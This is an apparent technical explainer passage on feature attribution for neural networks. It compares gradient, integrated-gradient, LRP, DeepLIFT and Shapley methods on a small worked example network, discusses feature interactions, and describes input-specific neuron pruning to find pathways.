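# Neuron-guided feature attribution and interactions between input features

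## Feature attribution, neurons and interactions

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much the output depended on each part of the input. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. For an image, the scores form a picture of the same size, bright where the pixels mattered, called an attribution map or saliency map. Neuron-guided attribution first scores a neural network's internal units, or neurons, then selects those that matter for the given input and traces them back to the input features. Its proponents argue that this captures interactions between features that scoring pixels directly misses, though whether it does depends largely on how "interaction" is defined.

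In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defined an attribution for a network F and an input x = (x1, …, xn) as a list of n numbers, the i-th of which is the contribution of xi to the prediction F(x), relative to a second input x′. They applied their own method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seem to be lesions. For a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the scores showed that the name "charles" wrongly pushed the network towards expecting a yes or no. Finding such flaws is still a main use of these methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate input attribution as helpful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but insufficient on its own for understanding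 how a network processes its inputs.

### A small network

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. In most of the networks discussed here, it then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each layer of neurons passes its activations to the next, and a final weighted sum gives the network's output.

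Three features and two neurons are enough to work through most of what follows:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x3)
- f = 2·h1 + 0.2·h2

Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent. Because h1 has a bias of −1, one feature alone brings its sum only to zero, so the neuron is active only when x1 and x2 are both present. The neuron h2 outputs x3 unchanged.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | f when x3 = 0 | f when x3 = 1 |
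|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), with output 2.2, and the comparison point is (0, 0, 0), with output 0.

### Gradients and baselines

The gradient is the measure of a feature's importance that takes the least computation. It is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that in an image classifier, a positive gradient at a pixel means that raising the pixel's value would raise the class score.

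A feature can be important even when a small change to it doesn't affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark the feature as irrelevant, even though changing x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output.

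Every claim about importance involves a comparison, as in "due to x not being 0". When people attribute an event to a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. Feature attribution makes this comparison using a baseline, a value that represents a feature's absence. The baseline is usually a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. Both choices can cause problems. For example, a black pixel may be a real part of the object, in which case setting it to black removes nothing.

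Different baselines can give different attributions for the same model and input, and each attribution can be correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), standard methods give each feature a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), they give x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, because only x2 differs from the baseline.

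### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

Once a baseline is fixed, the obvious score for a feature is its marginal contribution, which is how much the output falls when the feature is replaced by its baseline value. In the small network, removing x1 from (1, 1, 1) lowers the output from 2.2 to 0.2, a contribution of 2. Removing only x2 also lowers it by 2, and removing only x3 lowers it by 0.2. These contributions add up to 4.2, nearly twice the output. Adding each feature on its own to the empty input gives a total that is too low. x1 and x2 each add 0 and x3 adds 0.2, which leaves 2 units of the output unattributed.

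A marginal contribution therefore depends on which other features are present when someone measures it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages over all the possibilities. Write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S keep their values and the rest sit at the baseline. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

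φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is a weight: if the features arrived in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the members of S came before i.

Two features can be added in two orders. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 3 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 6 with both. The first feature raises the output by 3 if it is added first and by 6 − 1 = 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The second raises it by 1 if it is added first and by 6 − 3 = 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2. The two values sum to 6.

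Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the result, and gives each player in a sum of games the sum of their scores in the separate games. Computing it exactly for n features takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the model, which is impractical much beyond twenty features, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has ten thousand. In practice, researchers approximate the value, often using gradients.

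In the small network, x1 contributes 2 when it is added after x2 and 0 when it is added before, so its score is the average, 1. By the same reasoning x2 also scores 1, and x3 scores 0.2 because it contributes that amount in any order. The scores (1, 1, 0.2) sum to 2.2, as they should. The model g = x1 + x2 + 0.2·x3 has the same scores even though x1 and x2 do not interact in it, so one score per feature is not enough to distinguish the two models.

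### Interaction

The difference between f and g is an interaction. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) says that two features interact in a function if the function cannot be written as a sum of two parts, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second. In x1·x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4), for example, x1 interacts with x2, and x2, x3 and x4 have a three-way interaction, but x1 and x3 do not interact.

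For two features that are each present or absent, there is a test that needs four evaluations:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

We can group the terms as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]. The first bracket is the effect of adding the first feature when the second is present, and the other bracket is its effect when the second is absent. If the function is additive, the two effects are equal and the result is zero. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the same quantity as the joint effect of two features minus the sum of their separate effects.

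In the small network, the test for x1 and x2 gives 2.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2 with x3 present and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 without it. So x1 and x2 interact with strength 2. The marginal contributions counted these 2 units twice, and the one-at-a-time additions omitted them. For x1 and x3, with x2 present, the test gives 2.2 − 2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.

A non-zero result shows that the two features interact, but a zero result only rules out an interaction across the four points tested. For example, if 0 means "absent" and 1 means "present", the test on ReLU(x1 + x2) with no bias gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the neuron's input never goes below zero. If "absent" means −1 instead, the same neuron gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. How strongly two features interact on a given input therefore depends on the baseline, just as importance does.

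Tsang and colleagues prove that in a feedforward network, where signals run only from input to output, any set of interacting features must feed, directly or through other neurons, into at least one common neuron. Paths that meet only in the final weighted sum create no interaction. In the small network, x1 and x2 meet at h1, and x3 never meets either of them before the output. Shared neurons alone are of very little help in identifying strong interactions, however, because nearly all weights in a trained network are non-zero, so nearly every neuron receives some input from every feature.

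An ordinary attribution map doesn't show interactions between input features. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed them. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) responded in *Explaining Explanations* by scoring pairs of features, arguing that interactions can help explain why some features matter more than others.

### Correlation is something else

Correlation between two features means that they tend to occur together in the data, whatever the model does with them. Interaction is a property of the function the model computes, and either can occur without the other.

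Input features can interact even when they are uncorrelated. If the inputs are two independent fair coin tosses and the model outputs 1 when exactly one shows heads, the four-term test gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Correlated features also don't have to interact. If two neighbouring pixels almost always have the same brightness and the model adds them up, the test gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, however strong the correlation is.

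Feature interactions and dependencies can occur in the same problem. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) predict house prices from longitude, latitude and closeness to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone but highly predictive together, because it takes both to fix a location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but a model that has the coordinates doesn't need it.

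Interaction and overlap between features can even hide each other. König and colleagues compare a target X1 + X2, where the features are independent, with a target X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, where the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance of the target and the pair explains all of it. In the second case, the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the loss from the overlap, so no score computed from those figures can detect either one. König and colleagues study predictive power over a whole dataset rather than one prediction, and their definition of pure interaction depends partly on how the features are distributed. Their measure therefore differs somewhat from the property of the model that the four-term test identifies, but the warning still applies.

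Correlation also affects the scores for a single prediction, depending on how "absent" is defined. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and in the data x2 is always a copy of x1, each being 0 or 1 equally often. At the input (1, 1), replacing absent features with zero gives Shapley values of 1 and 0. Some researchers prefer to average the output over the inputs in the data that have the same values for the present features. Either feature alone then determines the output, so each gets 1/4, even though the model ignores x2. Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute over which method is right. Replacing absent features with a baseline reflects what the model computes, but it may evaluate the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) here.

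### The idea behind scoring neurons

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, proposed measuring the importance of inputs to image classifiers by removing hidden neurons instead of pixels. Deleting one pixel from a photograph leaves the object as recognisable as before, so it reveals little about that pixel's importance. Deleting every possible group of pixels would reveal much more but take too long. A hidden neuron responds to a combination of inputs, so a score for the neuron may credit a combination that scoring pixels one at a time would miss. In the small network, setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 2, which is the strength of the interaction between x1 and x2.

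Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) later developed the idea into a method, the pathway gradient, again for image classifiers, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. In 2019 they had justified the idea by writing that hidden neurons capture the "interdependence" of input elements, which could mean correlation or interaction. Their 2021 argument is instead about correlation. Ideally, they reason, one would find the pixels that belong together, such as those of a single object, and compute one Shapley value for the group. They argue that scoring neurons does this indirectly, because neurons correspond to correlated groups of pixels. In a footnote they distinguish correlation from interaction, which they say the Shapley value already accounts for. The neuron h1 fits the 2019 wording better than the 2021 argument, because it detects x1 and x2 together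 whether or not the two tend to occur together in the data.

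## How gradient and propagation methods divide credit between interacting features

In the small network, x1 and x2 together produce 2 units of output through the neuron h1, and neither produces any of it alone. A method that gives one score per feature has to assign those 2 units to individual features, and the common methods do this differently. Gradient methods use the slope of the output. Propagation methods pass the output's value back layer by layer to the input.

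### Gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient scores feature i by ∂F/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input. One backward pass computes it for every feature. The pass multiplies by the weight at each connection, and at each ReLU by 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. A feature's score is the sum of these products over all paths from the feature to the output. At (1, 1, 1) both neurons of the small network are active. The only path from x1 has weights 1 and 2, so x1's score is 2. The three scores are (2, 2, 0.2).

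The input feature with the largest gradient does not always contribute most to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an extra euro there would add more capital. But if someone puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to their capital and the second only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one.

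Gradient times input turns the slope into a contribution by multiplying:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

All the features in the example equal 1, so the scores stay at (2, 2, 0.2). They sum to 4.2, although the output is 2.2. The difference of −2 comes from the bias of h1, which is −1 and reaches the output through a weight of 2. In any ReLU network, the output equals the sum of each input times its gradient plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. A map that shows only the inputs leaves out the biases, and in this example the bias makes x1 and x2 interact.

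These scores can also jump when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As x rises just past 10, the feature's score jumps from 0 to slightly over 10 and the bias gets a score of −10, although the output barely moves from 0. In the small network, the scores of x1 and x2 jump from 0 to about 1 each as both features pass 0.5 together.

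### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line and averages the results. In the small network, the line runs through the points (α, α, α). The input to h1 is 2α − 1, so the neuron is inactive for the first half of the line and active for the second. The slope for x1 is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, which averages to 1. The slope for x3 is 0.2 throughout. The scores (1, 1, 0.2) sum to 2.2, so completeness holds.

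The straight line is only one possible path from the baseline to the input. Any path along which the features move steadily from their baseline values to their input values gives scores that satisfy completeness, but the scores can differ greatly. If the path raises x1 from 0 to 1 before raising x2, the neuron h1 stays inactive while x1 rises and responds only to x2, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 2. If x2 rises first, x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0. Averaging each feature's scores over all orders of raising the features one at a time gives its Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and identical values.

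For images, researchers still disagree about the best path. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that the straight line adds fine texture and noise at the same rate as the main shapes, and that the network's erratic response to the noise ends up in the map. Their path adds large structures first and detail later. They report cleaner maps but note that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't show that the scores are more faithful to the network.

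### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed guided backpropagation as a way to visualise what image networks detect. It follows the same backward pass as the gradient with one extra condition. If a signal r arrives at a neuron with input z during the backward pass, the neuron passes on

r if z > 0 and r > 0, and otherwise 0.

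The plain gradient requires only that z > 0. Every weight in the small network is positive, so guided backpropagation again gives (2, 2, 0.2). If the weight on h2 were −0.2, the gradient for x3 would be −0.2 and guided backpropagation would give 0. Guided backpropagation can therefore miss features that count against the output, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. Its pictures are sharp partly because it tends to reconstruct the input image regardless of the network's output.

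### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ for its weight into neuron j, and zⱼ for the total input to j, including the bias. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to each contribution to that total:

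Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

The small number ε only prevents division by zero, and the calculations here ignore it. In the small network, the output of 2.2 splits into 2 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. The total input to h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Feature x1 contributes 1 of that total, so it receives 1/1 of the neuron's relevance, which is 2. Feature x2 also receives 2, and the bias receives −2. The scores are (2, 2, 0.2), the same as for gradient times input.

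The epsilon rule gives the same scores as multiplying the input by the gradient in every ReLU network. Ancona and colleagues prove that the rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a neuron's output to its input replaces the slope. The ratio and the slope are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one. With other neuron types, the two methods give different scores. A sigmoid neuron, for example, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero and the scores concentrate on a few features.

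The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let Pⱼ be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, and Nⱼ the total size of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign. With [u]⁺ for the positive part of a number and [u]⁻ for the size of its negative part, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α·[aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺/Pⱼ − β·[aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁻/Nⱼ ) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

The setting α = 1, β = 0 ignores negative contributions, including the bias at h1. x1 and x2 therefore share the neuron's relevance of 2 equally, and the final scores are (1, 1, 0.2). With α = 2 and β = 1 at h1, the features would get 2 each and the bias −2, as under the epsilon rule. The rule's handling of the bias thus determines whether the 2 units of joint output count once or twice.

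### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the baseline as well as on the input and explains the difference. Its rescale rule replaces the slope of each neuron with a ratio of changes, called a multiplier:

m = Δh / Δz,

where Δz and Δh are the changes in the neuron's input and output between the two runs. The backward pass then works as it does for the gradient, multiplying weights and multipliers along each path and adding the paths up. At the end, it multiplies each feature's total by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

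On the baseline (0, 0, 0), the input to h1 is −1 and its output is 0. On (1, 1, 1), its input and output are both 1. The input has changed by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 1/2. Feature x1 scores 1 × 1/2 × 2 = 1, x2 scores the same and x3 scores 0.2. The bias is equal in both runs, so it cancels and receives no credit. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as the epsilon rule if the network has no biases and its neurons output 0 for an input of 0. The two methods give different results for h1 because it has a bias of −1.

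A DeepLIFT multiplier is the neuron's average slope between the two runs. DeepLIFT and IG therefore give identical scores when the network has one hidden layer followed by a plain weighted sum. In deeper networks DeepLIFT only approximates IG, because it multiplies the neurons' average slopes, while IG averages the product of their slopes.

The difference makes DeepLIFT sensitive to the network's wiring. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) have equal outputs on every input. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, both output 1 and IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a serious flaw, since training could arrive at either version. They make the same objection to LRP, although it doesn't apply to the epsilon rule in a ReLU network, where that rule equals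 gradient times input.

DeepLIFT can also violate completeness when a network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but their version of DeepLIFT attributes 1 to each feature, for a total of 2. IG attributes 3/4 to x1 and 1/4 to x2.

### Where the methods agree

The interaction in the small network resembles a logical AND, because both features have to be present. Shrikumar and colleagues use the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which behaves like an OR. When each feature is zero or one, y is 0 if both are absent and 1 otherwise. The four-term interaction test gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The interaction is negative because either feature makes the other redundant.

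| Method | AND: small network at (1, 1, 1), output 2.2 | OR: y at (1, 1), output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, epsilon rule | (2, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Removing one feature at a time | (2, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 1, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
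| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (1, 1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | (1, 1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that directly removing features fails to capture synergy between them. More exactly, the table suggests that removal credits each feature with the whole joint effect when both are needed, and credits neither when either one is enough. The α = 1, β = 0 rule looks like IG in the AND column, but in the OR column it gives all the relevance to the output's bias of 1 and none to the features.

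IG and the Shapley value also differ when the features have different values. At (1, 0.5, 1) the small network outputs 1.2, of which 1 comes from h1. The Shapley value splits this 1 equally between x1 and x2, because neither has any effect without the other. IG, DeepLIFT and the α = 1, β = 0 rule all give 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, in proportion to their values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x1, the smaller value, which sets the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". The rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter, and they designed a second rule, RevealCancel, to come closer to the Shapley value.

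### Independent effects and interaction effects

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) offers a common way to describe such differences using the Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of terms calculated from its derivatives at one point. Each term is a constant times powers of the features' changes from their baselines, such as (x1 − x′1)² or (x1 − x′1)(x2 − x′2). A term with a single feature is an independent effect. A term with several features is an interaction effect, because it is zero if any of them is at its baseline.

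Adding up the terms that involve the same features gives

F(x) = F(x′) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S),

where ψ(i) is the whole independent effect of feature i and J(S) is the whole interaction effect of a set S of two or more features. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals a quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi dividend:

J(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} F(x_T),

where x_T keeps the features in T and puts all the others at the baseline. For a pair of features, this is the four-term test with everything else absent. In the small network ψ(3) is 0.2, J({1, 2}) is 2 and all the other effects are zero.

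An attribution method then amounts to a set of weights for sharing these effects out:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·ψ(j) + Σ_S w_{i,S}·J(S).

One example is a network that recognises a study room from three objects, each present (1) or absent (0): F = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2, so the output is 5 when all are present. The Shapley value gives each object a third of the interaction, so the book scores 3⅔ and the desk and lamp score ⅔ each. Removing one object at a time credits each object with the whole interaction, so the book scores 5 and the desk and lamp score 2 each, which sums to 9 rather than 5.

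The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its features, while IG divides each Taylor term in proportion to the features' exponents. For example, IG gives 2/5 of the term x1²·x2·x3² to x1, 1/5 to x2 and 2/5 to x3, where the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each. Deng and colleagues say that in images IG usually gives a larger share to pixels with larger values, such as white ones, and suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better.

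They propose three principles for a fair allocation:

- **Low approximation error:** the scores should account for nearly all the terms of the expansion. Gradient times input, the epsilon rule and Grad-CAM, a method that scores neurons in a late layer, fail because they use only first-order terms.
- **No allocation to unrelated features:** an effect should go only to the features that produce it. The alpha-beta rule and its special case Deep Taylor fail, because they can give a positive contributor part of an interaction among negative ones. Removing whole patches of an image fails too, since every pixel in a patch gets the patch's score.
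- **Complete allocation:** the shares of an effect should add up to the effect. Removing single features or patches counts an interaction several times, and so does Prediction Difference, which averages the result of removal over many replacement values.

Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles: the Shapley value, IG, the two DeepLIFT rules, expected gradients (IG averaged over many baselines) and Deep SHAP (the Shapley value applied layer by layer). Deng and colleagues caution that satisfying the principles doesn't make a method ideal. The min(x1, x2) example supports this, since IG and the Shapley value both satisfy them but give different attributions.

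The comparison is less uniform than the single formula makes it appear, because the expansions start from different points. The proofs expand the network around the baseline for IG, the Shapley value and the removal methods, but around the input itself for gradient times input and, by equivalence, the epsilon rule. For the alpha-beta rule and DeepLIFT, the proofs treat each layer separately. The allocated effects are therefore between neurons in neighbouring layers, and the results don't automatically carry over to interactions between input features.

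Which effects count as "independent" depends on the starting point. Deng and colleagues conclude that gradient times input allocates only independent effects. In the study room, however, it gives (5, 2, 2), the same scores as removing one object at a time. The desk's 2 comes entirely from the interaction, because its slope, 2·lamp·book, is non-zero only when the lamp and the book are both present. Measured from the baseline, gradient times input counts the interaction three times.

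ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because a ReLU has no derivative at zero and no curvature elsewhere. In the small network, h1 is flat around the baseline, so a Taylor expansion there has no terms in x1 or x2, even though together they produce most of the output. Deng and colleagues suggest analysing a network that uses a smooth substitute, softplus, which is log(1 + eᶻ), to gain insight into the ReLU version. A sharper softplus, log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k, comes closer to ReLU as k grows, but for k of 2 or more, the expansion of h1 around the baseline no longer converges at the input (1, 1, 1). The Harsanyi dividend avoids this problem because it needs only the network's outputs, so the value of 2 for J({1, 2}) is valid for the original network.

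Deng and colleagues checked seven of their formulas on small models trained to recognise handwritten digits. In a network with sigmoid neurons, the predicted scores differed from the actual ones by at most 2.69 percent. This was an easy test because they used no ReLU networks and their baseline was the input plus a random perturbation, which doesn't resemble the blank images people normally use.

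### Split credit and local slopes

IG and Shapley values include interaction effects in each feature's score. In the small network, x1's score of 1 is entirely its half of an interaction. But a single feature's score doesn't show how much of it comes from interactions, so recovering them requires scoring pairs or larger sets of features. Janizek and colleagues score pairs by extending IG to second derivatives.

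A gradient measures how the output changes with one feature while the others stay at their current values, so an interaction can change the gradient without appearing as a separate part of it. For the function x1·x2, the slope with respect to x1 is x2. At x2 = 1 the slope is 1, the same as for the function x1, which has no interaction. Detecting the dependence on x2 requires comparing the slopes at different values of x2.

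On sufficiently smooth models, the practical gap between the two can be small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study every method that is complete, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and is linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. For any such method and any chosen point x₀, they prove that

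scores = ∇F(x₀) × (x − x′) + the method's scores for a remainder R,

with the multiplication done feature by feature. If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first part is gradient times input. The remainder depends on the model's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slopes change. If M is the largest curvature of the model over inputs between 0 and 1, and d is the number of features, the size of the remainder's scores is at most L·d·M/2. The constant L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly.

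This bound covers Shapley values, which depend on a finite number of outputs, but not IG. A model can have tiny outputs everywhere and still have steep slopes along the path, so no such L exists for IG. IG's formula still leads to a similar conclusion, because if the slopes hardly change along the path, their average is close to the slope at the end.

Interactions between features are a form of curvature, so the result implies that these methods resemble gradient times input when interactions and other curvature in the function are weak. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend it to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly, but M grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, and d is ten thousand or more for an ordinary image. In the small network, IG gives x1 only half of what gradient times input gives it.

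### Attribution as a game played backward

All the backward methods pass a signal from the output through the neurons to the input, and the attribution map records only what arrives. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes this process as a game between two players on the network's graph. A piece starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when the piece crosses a connection with a negative weight. A feature's attribution is the total weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the other's.

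The paper proves that gradients and the alpha-beta rule correspond to equilibria, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, of two versions of this game. In the Stopping Game, players continue through active neurons and stop at inactive ones. The piece takes each connection with probability proportional to the size of its weight, and each step multiplies the route's weight by the sum of the sizes of the available weights. From the output of the small network, the piece goes to h1 with probability 2/2.2, and the route's weight becomes 2.2. From h1 it goes to x1 with probability 1/2, and the route's weight doubles. Weighted by probability, the routes to x1 therefore total 2.2 × 2/2.2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, which is the gradient.

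In the Routing Game, players choose where to move a piece and receive a bonus for varying their choices. At the standard temperature of 1, the best strategy is to choose each connection with probability proportional to its contribution, which is the weight times the activation. For α = 1, β = 0, the piece reaches x1 with probability 10/11 × 1/2. Multiplying this probability by the output of 2.2 gives 1, the alpha-beta rule's score for x1.

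Changing the rules of the game produces new attribution methods. For example, a lower temperature concentrates the routes on the largest contributions. At a temperature of 1/2, the choice at the output depends on the squares of 2 and 0.2, so the share of x3 drops from 1/11 to 1/101. The paper reports that one such variant located objects better than every method it was compared with on an image transformer, a type of network for which LRP needs additional rules.

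The routes contain information that the map leaves out. The additive model g = x1 + x2 + 0.2·x3, built with one neuron per feature, has the same α = 1, β = 0 scores as the small network, (1, 1, 0.2). But the routes to x1 and x2 go through separate neurons in g, while in the small network they all go through h1. A shared neuron makes an interaction possible but doesn't prove one exists.

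## Scoring neurons and selecting a pathway

A neuron-guided method first selects which neurons to keep for a given input and output, then traces the output back to the input. The selected neurons form a pathway, a smaller network that runs from the input to the output. Some researchers look for the fewest neurons that still produce the original output. Khakzar and colleagues instead score each neuron by how much the output depends on it and keep the top scorers. They object to the first approach because a set of neurons can reproduce the original output without having contributed to it.

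### Pruning for a single input

Pruning usually means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster for all inputs. To find a pathway, researchers prune for one input only. Let a be the list of activations of all N neurons on the input x, and let m be a list of N ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a neuron and 0 replaces its activation with zero. With Φ for the network's output, the pruning objective is

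minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)) over m, with at most κ ones in m.

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, L measures how far the pruned output is from the original, and κ is the number of neurons allowed. If κ is 1 in the small network, the objective selects h1, because keeping h1 gives an output of 2, which is closer to the original output of 2.2 than the 0.2 from keeping h2.

N neurons allow 2ᴺ masks, and VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has more than thirteen million neurons on an ordinary photograph. Distillation Guided Routing, a method that Wang, Su and colleagues proposed in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, makes the search manageable by replacing the ones and zeros with adjustable gates. Each gate λ is a number that multiplies the output of one channel, which is a single detector applied at every position in the image. The method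 looks for gates that

minimise L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ·Σ|λ|, with every λ ≥ 0.

Here Λ stands for all the gates, and L compares the class probabilities of the original network with those of the gated one. The second term penalizes the total size of the gates, which pushes the gates of dispensable channels to zero. The weight γ, which Wang, Su and colleagues set to 0.05, controls the strength of this penalty.

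All gates start at 1, so the gated network initially matches the original. The method then takes 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image, changing only the gates and keeping them between 0 and 10. It picks the gates with the lowest loss among the steps where the network's top prediction is still the original one. If no step qualifies, it resets all the gates to 1. The method never uses the correct label, so it can also find a pathway for a wrong prediction.

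A gate above 1 amplifies its channel. In the small network, a gate of 1.1 on h1 and 0 on h2 reproduces the output of 2.2 exactly with one neuron. Wang, Su and colleagues allow such gates so that the remaining channels can compensate for the missing ones, but the pathway can then contain activations the original network never had.

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method kept an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels without changing the top prediction, as its selection rule requires. The reduced network ranked the correct class among its top five predictions for 88.5% of images, compared with 90.0% for the full network. Two simpler methods, which repeatedly removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the prediction changed, kept nearly 90% of the network.

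Wang, Su and colleagues also switched off the selected channels in the full network, starting with those that had the largest gates. Removing the top 1% of the selected channels (0.13% of all channels) lowered top-1 accuracy by about 34%, and removing all the selected channels brought it close to zero. So the gates identify channels that the network needs, at least when the gates start at 1.

### How pruning can activate dead neurons

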